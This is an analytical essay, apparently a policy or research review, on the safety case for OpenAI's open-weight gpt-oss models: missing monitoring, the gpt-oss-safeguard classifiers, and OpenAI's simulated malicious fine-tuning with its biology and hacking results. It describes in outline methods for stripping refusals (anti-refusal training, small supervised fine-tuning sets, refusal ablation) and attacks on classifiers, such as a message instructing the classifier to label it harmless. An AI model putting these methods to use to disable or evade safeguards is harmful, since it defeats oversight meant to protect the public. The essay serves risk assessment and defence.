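| Blocked websites | The operator decides which sites the model can open |

The loss of account reviews may matter most. When OpenAI worked with outside experts to study how someone might use its models to make a biological weapon, it concluded that the person would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. That would give OpenAI many chances to notice a customer doing this, but it would have no way to notice someone running gpt-oss on a private computer.

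o4-mini responded safely to 77.9% of the red teamers' difficult biology prompts, ten percentage points below ChatGPT agent, which relied on monitors to catch its remaining failures. OpenAI did not publish a score for gpt-oss on these prompts. If gpt-oss performs similarly to o4-mini, as it does on most other refusal tests, roughly one in five of its responses would be unsafe, and nothing would check them before the user read them.

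A closed product can also improve after outsiders find faults in it. Between May and August 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute repeatedly probed prototypes of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 while OpenAI strengthened their safeguards. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes in the products. Similar reports about gpt-oss could only help OpenAI improve its next open model.

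### What OpenAI asks of others, and what it can enforce

OpenAI's advice to companies that deploy gpt-oss is fairly short. Besides its points about extra safeguards, reasoning text and the harmony format, OpenAI asks them to delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. It also asks hosting companies to prevent their customers from using developer messages to get around the rules. It does not specify which monitors deployers should install or how well those monitors should perform.

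OpenAI's help page says that the company does not help with other people's installations of gpt-oss and does not receive the data they process unless they choose to share it or use one of its hosting partners. Anyone who sees harmful output from gpt-oss can report it through an online form. Such a report could get a ChatGPT user banned, but if the person is running gpt-oss at home, it is unclear what OpenAI could do beyond passing the report on to others.

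The legal terms add little protection. Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, lists no forbidden uses and grants copyright permission irrevocably. The separate usage policy requires people to obey the law, which they have to do anyway. The policy might give OpenAI a contractual claim against a user who committed a crime with the model, but OpenAI would first have to discover the crime and identify the user. It might then have to show that the user accepted the policy by downloading the model. The licence lets anyone redistribute the model, and acceptance would be harder to show if the user had got it from a third party.

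The policy does not cover harmful uses that are legal. Users of ChatGPT agent agree not to bypass OpenAI's protections, but gpt-oss users make no such agreement. Someone who trains the refusals out of gpt-oss and publishes the result breaks neither the licence nor the policy if this is legal where they live. Sites that host models can set stricter rules and remove models that break them, but Casper and colleagues write that these sites can struggle to find those models among the many they host.

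### gpt-oss-safeguard

Twelve weeks after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI published two classifiers that address part of this gap. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the classifiers, which were made by fine-tuning the two gpt-oss models and judge whether a text breaks a set of rules. The developer supplies the rules along with the text, and the classifier returns a verdict and the reasoning behind it. For example, a gaming forum could write rules against cheating, and a review site could write rules against fake reviews.

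Developers normally build a classifier by training a model on thousands of labelled examples, and they have to retrain it if the rules change. With gpt-oss-safeguard, they can edit the policy instead. OpenAI based it on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool trained to match the judgments of human experts. Safety Reasoner reviews content for products including GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, and in some recent launches safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. A business that wanted comparable protection for gpt-oss might therefore have to pay for a lot of additional computing.

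OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the classifiers includes three tests of how well they classify. In the hardest, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right about all of them. The other two use public datasets, and their scores combine the share of harmful content a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. All the figures are percentages.

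| | Several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5's reasoning model | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The extra training clearly helped on the hardest test, where the larger classifier beat ordinary gpt-oss by almost fourteen points and also beat GPT-5's reasoning model. The gains on the public datasets were smaller. OpenAI also admits that a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to run on everything on a large platform. Internally, OpenAI handles this by using small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner checks.

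Most of the safety results in the report measure how the classifiers behave as chatbots, a use OpenAI advises against. OpenAI reran the gpt-oss tests for harmful responses, jailbreaks and conflicting instructions to check that the classifiers would be acceptable if people used them that way anyway. They did worse than gpt-oss on several of these tests. The smaller classifier gave safe responses in 65.7% of the hard conversations about violent crime, compared with 74.4% for gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI did not repeat the adversarial fine-tuning, reasoning that the earlier results still applied because it had not trained the classifiers on additional biology or cybersecurity data.

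The report has no results for particular dangers such as biological weapons, so a deployer cannot tell how much dangerous biological content the classifiers would miss. It also has no test of attacks on the classification itself, such as a harmful message that ends with an instruction to label it harmless. OpenAI considers resistance to jailbreaks less important here because it recommends the classifiers for internal use only, but an internal classifier still processes text that attackers wrote.

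OpenAI's help page recommends putting the policy in the developer message and the text to be judged in the user message, so the classifier has to follow the developer over the user. One of the chatbot tests suggests that it may not do this reliably. When a developer message forbade a phrase and a user tried to extract it, the larger classifier withheld the phrase 78.9% of the time and the smaller one only 43.9% (in a column that OpenAI mistakenly labelled with the larger model's name). The classifiers might do better at judging text against a policy, but OpenAI would have to test them on that task to show it.

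An honest business that runs gpt-oss can use gpt-oss-safeguard to check the model's inputs and outputs against the business's own rules, which is a useful replacement for one of the missing protections. It does not supply the human reviewers or let anyone see one person's behaviour across many services. It also has no effect on malicious users, who would not install it.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

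Anyone with the weights can train refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss for its own tests. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards. A company can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally by fine-tuning it on company documents.

Researchers have tried many ways to make models resist such training, but methods applied after the main training have so far had disappointing results. Their developers often report that a model withstood thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, however, the best methods last for only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

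*Deep Ignorance* shows how filtering might be combined with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt, which filtering could not do, but it quickly failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text. Models with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than models with either one. Still, every model's protections failed when the researchers fine-tuned it on the missing subject and then gave it the relevant passage. They also tried teaching models false biology, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge.

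Filtering training data seems to limit dangerous knowledge but not bad behaviour. A model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen, and these come from a small part of the training text. It needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to try to comply with a bad request, and models trained without toxic text have not been reliably harder to corrupt. Hacking may be difficult to filter out because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

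Work on these methods continued in 2026. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* applied filtering to models that learn from protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at viral proteins without reducing their performance on other proteins. The study still describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem. *DETER* also tries to build in resistance during pretraining, but does so by suppressing capabilities.

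It is hard to say how much resistance to fine-tuning would be enough. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which many people could afford to rent, and someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be the real obstacle for attackers. The dataset and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make and covered only harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. They concede that nobody yet knows how much effort an attacker would need to assemble a dataset of actual dangerous knowledge, or how well a model would learn from it.

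## How OpenAI simulated a malicious fine-tuner

Before gpt-oss, developers of open models usually estimated the harm a release could do by sending the model unsafe requests and reporting how often it refused. Wallace and colleagues point out that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker would not use. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, for example, the released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score revealed almost nothing about its knowledge. After OpenAI retrained the model, it scored above the human experts.

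OpenAI therefore acted as the attacker itself. It trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, trained it further in biology and in hacking, and tested the results. The researchers describe the process only in outline to avoid helping real attackers, and OpenAI has not released the retrained models.

### The assumed attacker

The simulated attacker has technical expertise and strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data on the harmful subject, and has a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. The attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. A group that could do so would gain little from OpenAI's weights, so this assumption keeps the experiment focused on what the release adds.

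The attacker's seven-figure budget is generous. At $2 an hour, roughly what an H100 cost to rent in 2025, the 2.1 million H100-hours that went into gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4.2 million. An attacker at the upper end of that range could pay for this much computing, but would still need staff, data and money for failed experiments. A lack of expertise is therefore the main thing stopping this attacker from building a model. The researchers do not report what their own runs cost, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI spent as much as the attacker it describes.

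The High threshold in biology concerns novices, but simulating an expert is still relevant because an expert can fine-tune the model once and share the result. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort potential attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. Tse and colleagues warn that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release.

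A company could also make gpt-oss more dangerous by accident. Hacking skills are useful for defence as well as attack, so fine-tuning the model for ordinary security work might make it better at both.

### Removing the refusals

OpenAI began with anti-refusal training, an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. After small adjustments to the training settings, the model refused almost no unsafe prompts and maintained its performance on general tests such as GPQA.

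Keeping the model's general ability matters because a compliant model that can no longer reason is of little use to an attacker. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against malicious fine-tuning, counts an attack as successful only if the resulting model complies with harmful requests and is still fluent and useful.

Earlier researchers had mostly removed refusals with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. This is simpler than reinforcement learning but can damage the model more. When Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used it on Meta's Llama 3 models in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, the models' scores on harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops for the larger models.

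### Training for biology

For the biology run, OpenAI trained the model to alternate between reasoning, searching the web and reading what it found. gpt-oss could already use a browser, but the researchers tried to make it better at browsing because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. They reused training data from Deep Research, OpenAI's web research tool.

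They also collected specialist material from several sources:

- public question sets in biology and chemistry
- private question sets, including one on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down
- synthetic exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures
- the unsafe requests from the anti-refusal training

The researchers made the synthetic exercises because early experiments showed that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at this kind of debugging. They had o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. OpenAI added more debugging data after the outside review. A novice probably could not have assembled all this material, which is one reason the researchers treat their result as an upper bound on what a novice could achieve.

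Some of the training material was similar to the tests. The researchers trained the model on one part of LAB-Bench, a public collection of biology questions, and tested it on a modified version of another part. Gryphon Scientific helped make both the training set and the test on tacit knowledge. Practice on similar questions could have raised the model's scores even if it never saw the test questions. For a worst-case estimate, this is the safer kind of error because it would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

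### Training for hacking

For the hacking run, OpenAI used 264 capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. Some came from high-school and college competitions, and others had no difficulty rating. They covered areas such as cryptography, web applications and reverse engineering. The model had a web browser and a terminal with several security-testing programs installed. CTFs suit reinforcement learning because a program can check whether the model has found the right string.

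The researchers kept the professional-level CTFs out of training and used them for the final test. A model that trains too long on a few hundred exercises may memorise them, so they used a separate public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. They first removed the Cybench challenges that overlapped with their other sets. They also tested the model in five simulated networks, where it had to combine many steps into a longer attack.

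Giving the model a browser created another problem, because people publish solutions to old CTFs online. OpenAI had o3 search a few times for every website with solutions or source code for the challenges, and blocked all the sites it found. It also blocked any page containing a challenge's hidden string, or its name unless that was a common security term. The researchers saw no cheating.

In the biology tests, OpenAI again blocked a list of sites. On at least two of these tests, a classifier also checked the model's browsing record for possible cheating, and people at OpenAI reviewed every case it flagged.

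Blocking sites makes the tests fairer but less like real use. In one biology test, the researchers blocked protocols.io, a site where scientists share laboratory procedures, although a real attacker could open it. The test therefore measures how well the model can solve a problem without finding the answer online. It makes sense to measure this because an attacker who can look up an answer needs the model less.

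### Why OpenAI chose this approach

OpenAI considered reinforcement learning the most suitable method for its imagined attacker, partly because the company's own training system can add skills while preserving a model's reasoning. OpenAI also tried two versions of supervised fine-tuning for hacking, but neither helped. In the first, it trained gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by an earlier version of o3. In the second, gpt-oss first reworded those attempts to reduce the mismatch between its own style and the training text.

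OpenAI also tried other ways to improve the model's performance. In hacking, it had the model propose several next steps and choose the best one. None of these additional methods raised hacking scores by more than four percentage points. In biology, OpenAI asked the model each question several times and took the most common answer, which did not help. It does not report a supervised training run in biology, so its evidence that reinforcement learning works better than supervised training comes only from hacking.

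The researchers used only the larger model because it was more capable. They made no version for AI self-improvement, the third category in the Preparedness Framework, because gpt-oss was not close to High in that category. They also thought further fine-tuning was unlikely to make it much better at long tasks, since it had already trained on many software and research problems. They say OpenAI did run its self-improvement tests on the anti-refusal version.

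The High threshold for self-improvement does seem to have been further off. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rated three much newer models High in biology and cybersecurity but still below High in self-improvement.

The paper covers a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, while the card covers the released version. Readers who want to see what the adversarial training added should therefore compare scores from before and after training within one document, rather than subtract a score in the card from one in the paper.

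### How close it came to a worst case

OpenAI tried only a few kinds of attack, so its result is a lower bound on the true worst case. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on what attackers can extract from a model, but this is true only if the testers do at least as well as real attackers would.

OpenAI had large advantages over most attackers. It used the training system it uses for its own reasoning models, had private data made with biosecurity specialists, and could use o3 without restriction to create exercises. It also knew exactly how it had trained gpt-oss. Very few outsiders could have matched this in August 2025, and those who could might have preferred to build their own model.

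On the other hand, the researchers list three ways they may have underestimated what the model could do. Their training data was fairly small and left out important skills. For example, it included many cryptography challenges but no real zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's makers do not yet know about. The model's tools were also simple. Other researchers have got better results from systems that keep track of progress and delegate work to several agents. An attacker could also add specialised hacking software or combine gpt-oss with other models.

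The third gap, the lack of additional pretraining, seems the most serious. The researchers note that many harmful capabilities depend on combining knowledge, and reinforcement learning adds less knowledge than pretraining does, so putting back the filtered documents might have raised the scores further. The assumed attacker could afford to try this, since even one million dollars buys 500,000 H100-hours at $2 an hour, almost a quarter of what the larger model's training run used. Finding the right documents would be harder than paying for the compute, and the browser may have made up for some of the missing knowledge, but OpenAI did not test either point.

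The researchers were not surprised that the hacking run helped only slightly, because gpt-oss had already had so much general training. But a small gain from one training run is weak evidence that a model has reached its limit. A year later, Z.ai greatly improved a model's hacking through further training alone. According to its model page, *GLM-5.3* has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and more than doubles its results on tests of exploiting vulnerabilities. Z.ai is a full-scale developer and may have spent far more than OpenAI's imagined attacker, so this does not show that such an attacker could do the same with gpt-oss.

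OpenAI's experiment is therefore a strong test of what reinforcement learning could add to gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, but a weaker test of what an attacker could add with new knowledge or better tools, since tools keep improving after a release.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

A month before the gpt-oss release, Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, published free software that measures something similar at much lower cost. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate these capabilities by multiplying two numbers:

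effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons or hacking. The questions are harmless in themselves. The software takes whichever answer the model gives the highest probability, so it gets an answer even if the model would have refused. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers.

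The toolkit removes safeguards in two ways. One is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and 51 of these pairs were enough. The other, refusal ablation, requires no training. It finds a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. Unlike fine-tuning, it barely affected the quality of the models' ordinary answers.

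On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to about 85% for the largest, with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% for both the smallest and the largest model, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest, because the larger model's refusals had blocked access to more knowledge. With their safeguards on, most of the models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so a test of the released versions would have missed the difference.

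Multiplying the two numbers gives only a rough measure of the danger, which will be too high if a model answers harmless questions well but dangerous ones poorly. The researchers also studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

The toolkit differs from OpenAI's method mainly in that it does not try to teach the model anything new. It is roughly equivalent to OpenAI's anti-refusal training without the biology and hacking runs. This makes it a less demanding test, but a developer without OpenAI's resources could run it.

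### Whether other developers have followed

Few, if any, other developers appear to have published a comparable test before releasing a model's weights. Before gpt-oss, Dombrowski and colleagues had found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their models with the safeguards removed. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, but Petropoulos and colleagues write that neither presented a comparable evaluation.

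Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, though it plans to test it in future. This assumption does not account for users who download a version that an expert has already altered.

Meta's results also show why the omission matters. Meta used gpt-oss-120b for comparison and noticed that the model sometimes gave general advice on a hacking challenge instead of attempting it. Meta thought this might have contributed to the model's 0% score on the hardest Cybench challenges. But OpenAI's researchers reported that the original gpt-oss never refused in their hacking tests. The two companies may have counted refusals differently, since a model that offers only general advice has not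 openly refused.

Outside researchers have adopted the idea more readily. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), for example, bases its tests on an attacker who fine-tunes a biological model on public data to help design dangerous viruses.

In November 2026, the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai went further and called worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". It also advises developers to estimate the safety gap before they train a model. Z.ai's own recent release suggests that practice may be far from this standard. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. OpenAI had given gpt-oss similar training only as an experiment and kept the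 resulting model private, whereas Z.ai published the model it had improved this way.

Z.ai did take precautions, first giving access to selected security partners. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that the company planned to hold back the weights for two weeks to do more safety evaluation. The framework presents this staged release as an example for other developers, but its account of the release does not mention adversarial fine-tuning.

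## What the fine-tuned model could do in biology and cybersecurity

After OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b was close to o3 in biology and slightly behind it in hacking. It beat human experts on questions about how to plan a biological attack, but was worse than experienced scientists at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. In the hacking tests, it could not break through any of five simulated networks without help.

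### What a score below o3 means

OpenAI used o3 as its main comparison because it had already judged o3 to be below High. But in its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the company warned that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It expected its models to reach that threshold soon, and three months later it treated ChatGPT agent as High. A model that roughly matches o3 in biology is therefore close to the threshold.

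The public also never had unrestricted access to o3. OpenAI ran a monitor that could block its answers on biological and chemical threats. In OpenAI's test on 309 unsafe conversations, collected in about a thousand hours of red teaming, the monitor missed four. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3 in biology, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful question into harmless parts. An attacker would need such workarounds to get that much help from o3, and the monitor could still block the answers, while someone who had fine-tuned gpt-oss would get it on every request.

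o3 was much further from High in hacking than in biology. Pattern Labs, a security company that tested o3 for OpenAI, found that it solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and concluded that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. A score near o3's is therefore more reassuring in hacking.

### Tests of biological knowledge

OpenAI compared the models with human experts on all five biology tests in the card, but it used more demanding standards for some tests than for others.

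| Test | Format | Human yardstick | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Fine-tuned model above; released model near 0% because it refuses |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert) and 80% (experts' consensus) | All models between the two |
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple choice, 350 questions | 40% (human average) | All models above |
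| ProtocolQA | Short answers, 108 questions | 42% (median expert) and 54% (consensus) | All models below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answers, 52 laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | All models below |

The long-form questions deal most openly with dangerous material. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, and they cover five stages of an attack: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Another language model, o1-preview, graded the answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's judgment.

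However, the test no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. In April, helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini both scored above 20% at every stage, and OpenAI noted that the test was close to saturation. The fine-tuned gpt-oss is one of several models that could write better answers than the experts did. The result shows that it has the relevant knowledge, but not whether it has more than o3.

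The tacit-knowledge test covers things that scientists rarely publish. To answer some questions, a person would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. Only people who have tried the procedure know the answers to others. OpenAI and Gryphon never published the questions, so the models cannot have been trained on them.

Four out of five individual experts scored below 63% on this test, which is the lower of the two expert marks. The higher mark, 80%, is the score the experts would get as a group if the most common answer to each question counted as theirs. The group can get a question right even when most of its members get it wrong. For example, if four out of ten experts choose the correct option and the other six are split evenly among three wrong ones, the correct option is still the most common answer. All the models, including gpt-oss before any fine-tuning,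 did better than a strong individual expert but worse than the group.

Wallace and colleagues found the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3 on this test, the only one of their four biology tests where it led. But in the card, OpenAI describes o3 as still the best model on this test. Slightly different versions of gpt-oss or chance could explain the discrepancy. A one-point lead is too small to matter, since giving o3 a browser in April had changed its score on the same test by seven points.

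The models beat the human average of 40% on the virology test, but that average was easy to beat. OpenAI explained in April that it ran the test with a single correct option per question, and that even GPT-4o, a much older model, scored above the human average. SecureBio's published version, the Virology Capabilities Test, is harder because a question can have several correct options. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on this version, within their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and it beat 94% of the experts when it answered the same questions as each of them.

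The difference in format explains why the human average is 40% in the card and 22% in the paper. Wallace and colleagues used the harder version, but only the 101 questions that do not need an image, because gpt-oss cannot read images. The 22% average comes from the full test, and humans might do better or worse on the text-only part, so it is only roughly comparable with gpt-oss's score.

### Tests of troubleshooting

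Both tests on which every model fell short required finding the cause of a failed experiment. OpenAI's conclusion about biology depends heavily on these tests. According to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), o3 had beaten the expert marks on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High, but in the card it names complex troubleshooting of laboratory procedures as the area where gpt-oss falls short.

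ProtocolQA began as a multiple-choice test by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question contains a published laboratory procedure with a serious error and describes what happened when somebody followed it. OpenAI removed the answer options, so the model has to explain in its own words how to fix the procedure. This is harder and more realistic, since scientists have no list of answers to choose from when an experiment fails. OpenAI also gave the test to 19 scientists, all with a PhD and more than a year of laboratory experience.

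In April, the helpful-only version of o3 with a browser beat the median scientist on ProtocolQA. In August, all models, including o3, scored below the median. o3 probably fell below it because the test changed, not because it got worse at biology. METR reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. OpenAI also reran o3 with a list of blocked websites. The corrected scores are more trustworthy.

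In the card, OpenAI describes the higher mark on this test, 54%, as the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the score of the 80th-percentile expert. The two scores could happen to be the same, but it is more likely that one label is a mistake. The paper's label is somewhat more plausible, because a consensus score depends on a most common answer, which is hard to define when people write their own. If the card's label is correct, a strong individual scientist might score well below 54%, and the models would be closer to such a person than the paper implies. Under either label, the models score below the 42% median.

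OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench for the gpt-oss release, partly because the procedures in ProtocolQA are public and might have been in a model's training data. It asked PhD scientists to write down procedures that they had used and that were not available online. If they adapted one from a publication, they had to change several steps. For each procedure, they wrote three questions in which someone makes a realistic mistake, such as breaking up a tissue sample incorrectly, and gets a bad result. Other experts checked the more than 100 procedures submitted, and OpenAI kept the best 52.

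Twelve other experts set the human scores by taking a short version of the test, with one question per procedure. Wallace and colleagues gave the models the same 52 questions. The 36.4% threshold is about 19 correct answers, and each question is worth almost two percentage points. With only twelve people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so replacing one or two of the experts might have moved the threshold by several points. The test is good because it measures practical knowledge that a model cannot look up, but a narrow miss would not be strong evidence that a model is below expert level.

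OpenAI had added training data aimed at troubleshooting, but the model still scored below the experts on both tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a browser. The specialist training seems to have contributed less. Since the first two changes are easy to make, this suggests that an attacker could get most of the improvement without expert help.

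### What the tests show about help to a novice

OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology describes how much a model helps a novice, but none of the five tests involves novices. OpenAI compares the model's answers with those of experts, rather than comparing what a novice can do with and without the model. Wallace and colleagues call most of the tests "benign proxies" for important steps in making a weapon.

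A model can perform worse than experts and still help a novice a great deal. For example, a biology student might be able to diagnose one in twenty failed experiments alone and six in twenty with a model's help. The student would still score below the experts on TroubleshootingBench. A model's below-expert score is therefore weak evidence that it gives little help.

High scores are also weak evidence that a novice would succeed. In an online discussion of the results, one participant with laboratory experience pointed out that making a biological weapon takes manual skills that are hard to write down. Examples include holding a pipette without contaminating the sample and knowing how much force to use when crushing cells. Even a model that answers every question correctly cannot do these things for a novice. gpt-oss also cannot examine a photograph of a failed culture, although an attacker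 could use another model for that.

A novice would also find it harder than an expert to notice when the model is wrong, and might lose weeks following a bad suggestion. OpenAI reports that, without a browser, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78.2% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA. Those questions are deliberately hard and are not about weapons, but the result shows that the model often answers when it does not know.

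Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, began that discussion with *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*. He was reasonably happy with the tests and thought OpenAI had presented them fairly, but he did not think they ruled out High capability. He personally guessed that there was about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect fit OpenAI's description of High, and about a 35% chance that o3 would. His view shows how an informed reader could accept all of OpenAI's scores and still doubt its conclusion.

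Another participant thought the opposite, that gpt-oss posed almost no risk because it was much less capable than its scores suggested. They believed OpenAI had trained the model to do well on well-known tests, and that it did worse than o4-mini on private or unusual ones. Greenblatt found this plausible. Such training is less of a problem for TroubleshootingBench and the tacit-knowledge test, which use unpublished questions, though OpenAI had trained the fine-tuned model on similar material.

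The best way to measure how much the model helps novices would be to give them a laboratory task, let only some of them use the model, and compare the results. The participant with laboratory experience believed that OpenAI was working with Los Alamos National Laboratory on such a trial. The card contains no such trial for gpt-oss. Its results support the claim that the fine-tuned model is no better than o3 on most written biology tests, but they don't show how much either model would help a novice.

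### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio tested gpt-oss independently, and OpenAI's two documents describe the results differently. In the card, OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model "remained below" its o3 models in overall reliability and depth. Wallace and colleagues report that it performed about as well as o3 on average.

The average in the paper comes from four written tests:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge a person needs to work with certain pathogens that experts selected.
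- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions about basic laboratory methods.
- The Virology Capabilities Test is the troubleshooting test described above, without the questions that need images.
- World-class Biology has 70 open questions that only a small number of experts could answer, graded against rubrics.

The card's verdict also covers other tests by SecureBio, which gave the model long biological design tasks, had it act as an agent in exercises involving DNA fragments and screening, and probed it by hand. OpenAI does not publish scores for these tests. Both statements are true if gpt-oss knows about as much as o3 but uses that knowledge less reliably over many steps.

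A small difference in reliability can have a large effect on a long task. If one model gets 93% of steps right and another gets 90%, and a single wrong step fails the task, the first would complete a ten-step task 48% of the time and the second 35%. On a test of single questions, the two models would look almost equal. These numbers are invented, but the effect is a common reason models with similar test scores differ in practice.

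"Reliability" may instead refer to how much the model's answers vary between attempts, which an average does not show. SecureBio may also have given more weight to the quality of the reasoning than to the final answer. OpenAI summarises the verdict in one sentence, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

For a novice planning a weapon, reliability over a long project is probably the more relevant measure, which favours the card's wording. But in the paper, the fine-tuned model was not clearly worse than o3 on four tests that OpenAI did not write. OpenAI's claim that it was worse than o3 in biology therefore depends on the company's own tests and on the unpublished part of SecureBio's work.

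Such tests have since become harder to run on closed models. In a later evaluation, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on pathogens and molecular biology, so SecureBio had to correct for the refusals to compare the models. This was not a problem with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues saw substantial refusals only on OpenAI's long-form questions, even before they removed the model's refusals.

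### Hacking exercises

OpenAI tested hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks. It had no scores from human professionals on either, but Wallace and colleagues expected that a professional could solve most of the challenges and all of the networks. They explain that a model that does badly on these tests is missing skills it would need to carry out attacks alone, but doing well does not necessarily mean it has reached High.

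The cybersecurity test set has more than 100 public challenges. Nearly all require chaining at least two steps, so copying a textbook example is not enough. On the professional-level challenges, which OpenAI had kept for the final test, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. On the college-level challenges, the unmodified gpt-oss ranked second to o3.

In the card, OpenAI calls these results comparable to o3's, but Wallace and colleagues write that every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on all the hacking tests. They also found that the extra training raised the professional score by less than the margin of error, so it may not have helped.

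Wallace and colleagues describe their margins of error as 95% intervals, but according to a footnote, they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers only 90%. If the footnote is right, true 95% intervals would be somewhat wider, further weakening the case for a real improvement.

### Repeated attempts

OpenAI reports the capture-the-flag results as pass@12, the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in twelve attempts. This is a sensible measure for hacking because an attacker can often try again and only has to succeed once. It also gives much higher scores than a single attempt would.

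If a model has a chance *p* of solving a challenge on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The pass@k score for a set of challenges is the average of these chances. Here is an invented set of four challenges:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 12 attempts | 367 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
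| 10% | 10% | 72% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 97% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average (pass@k) | 15% | 46% | 74% |

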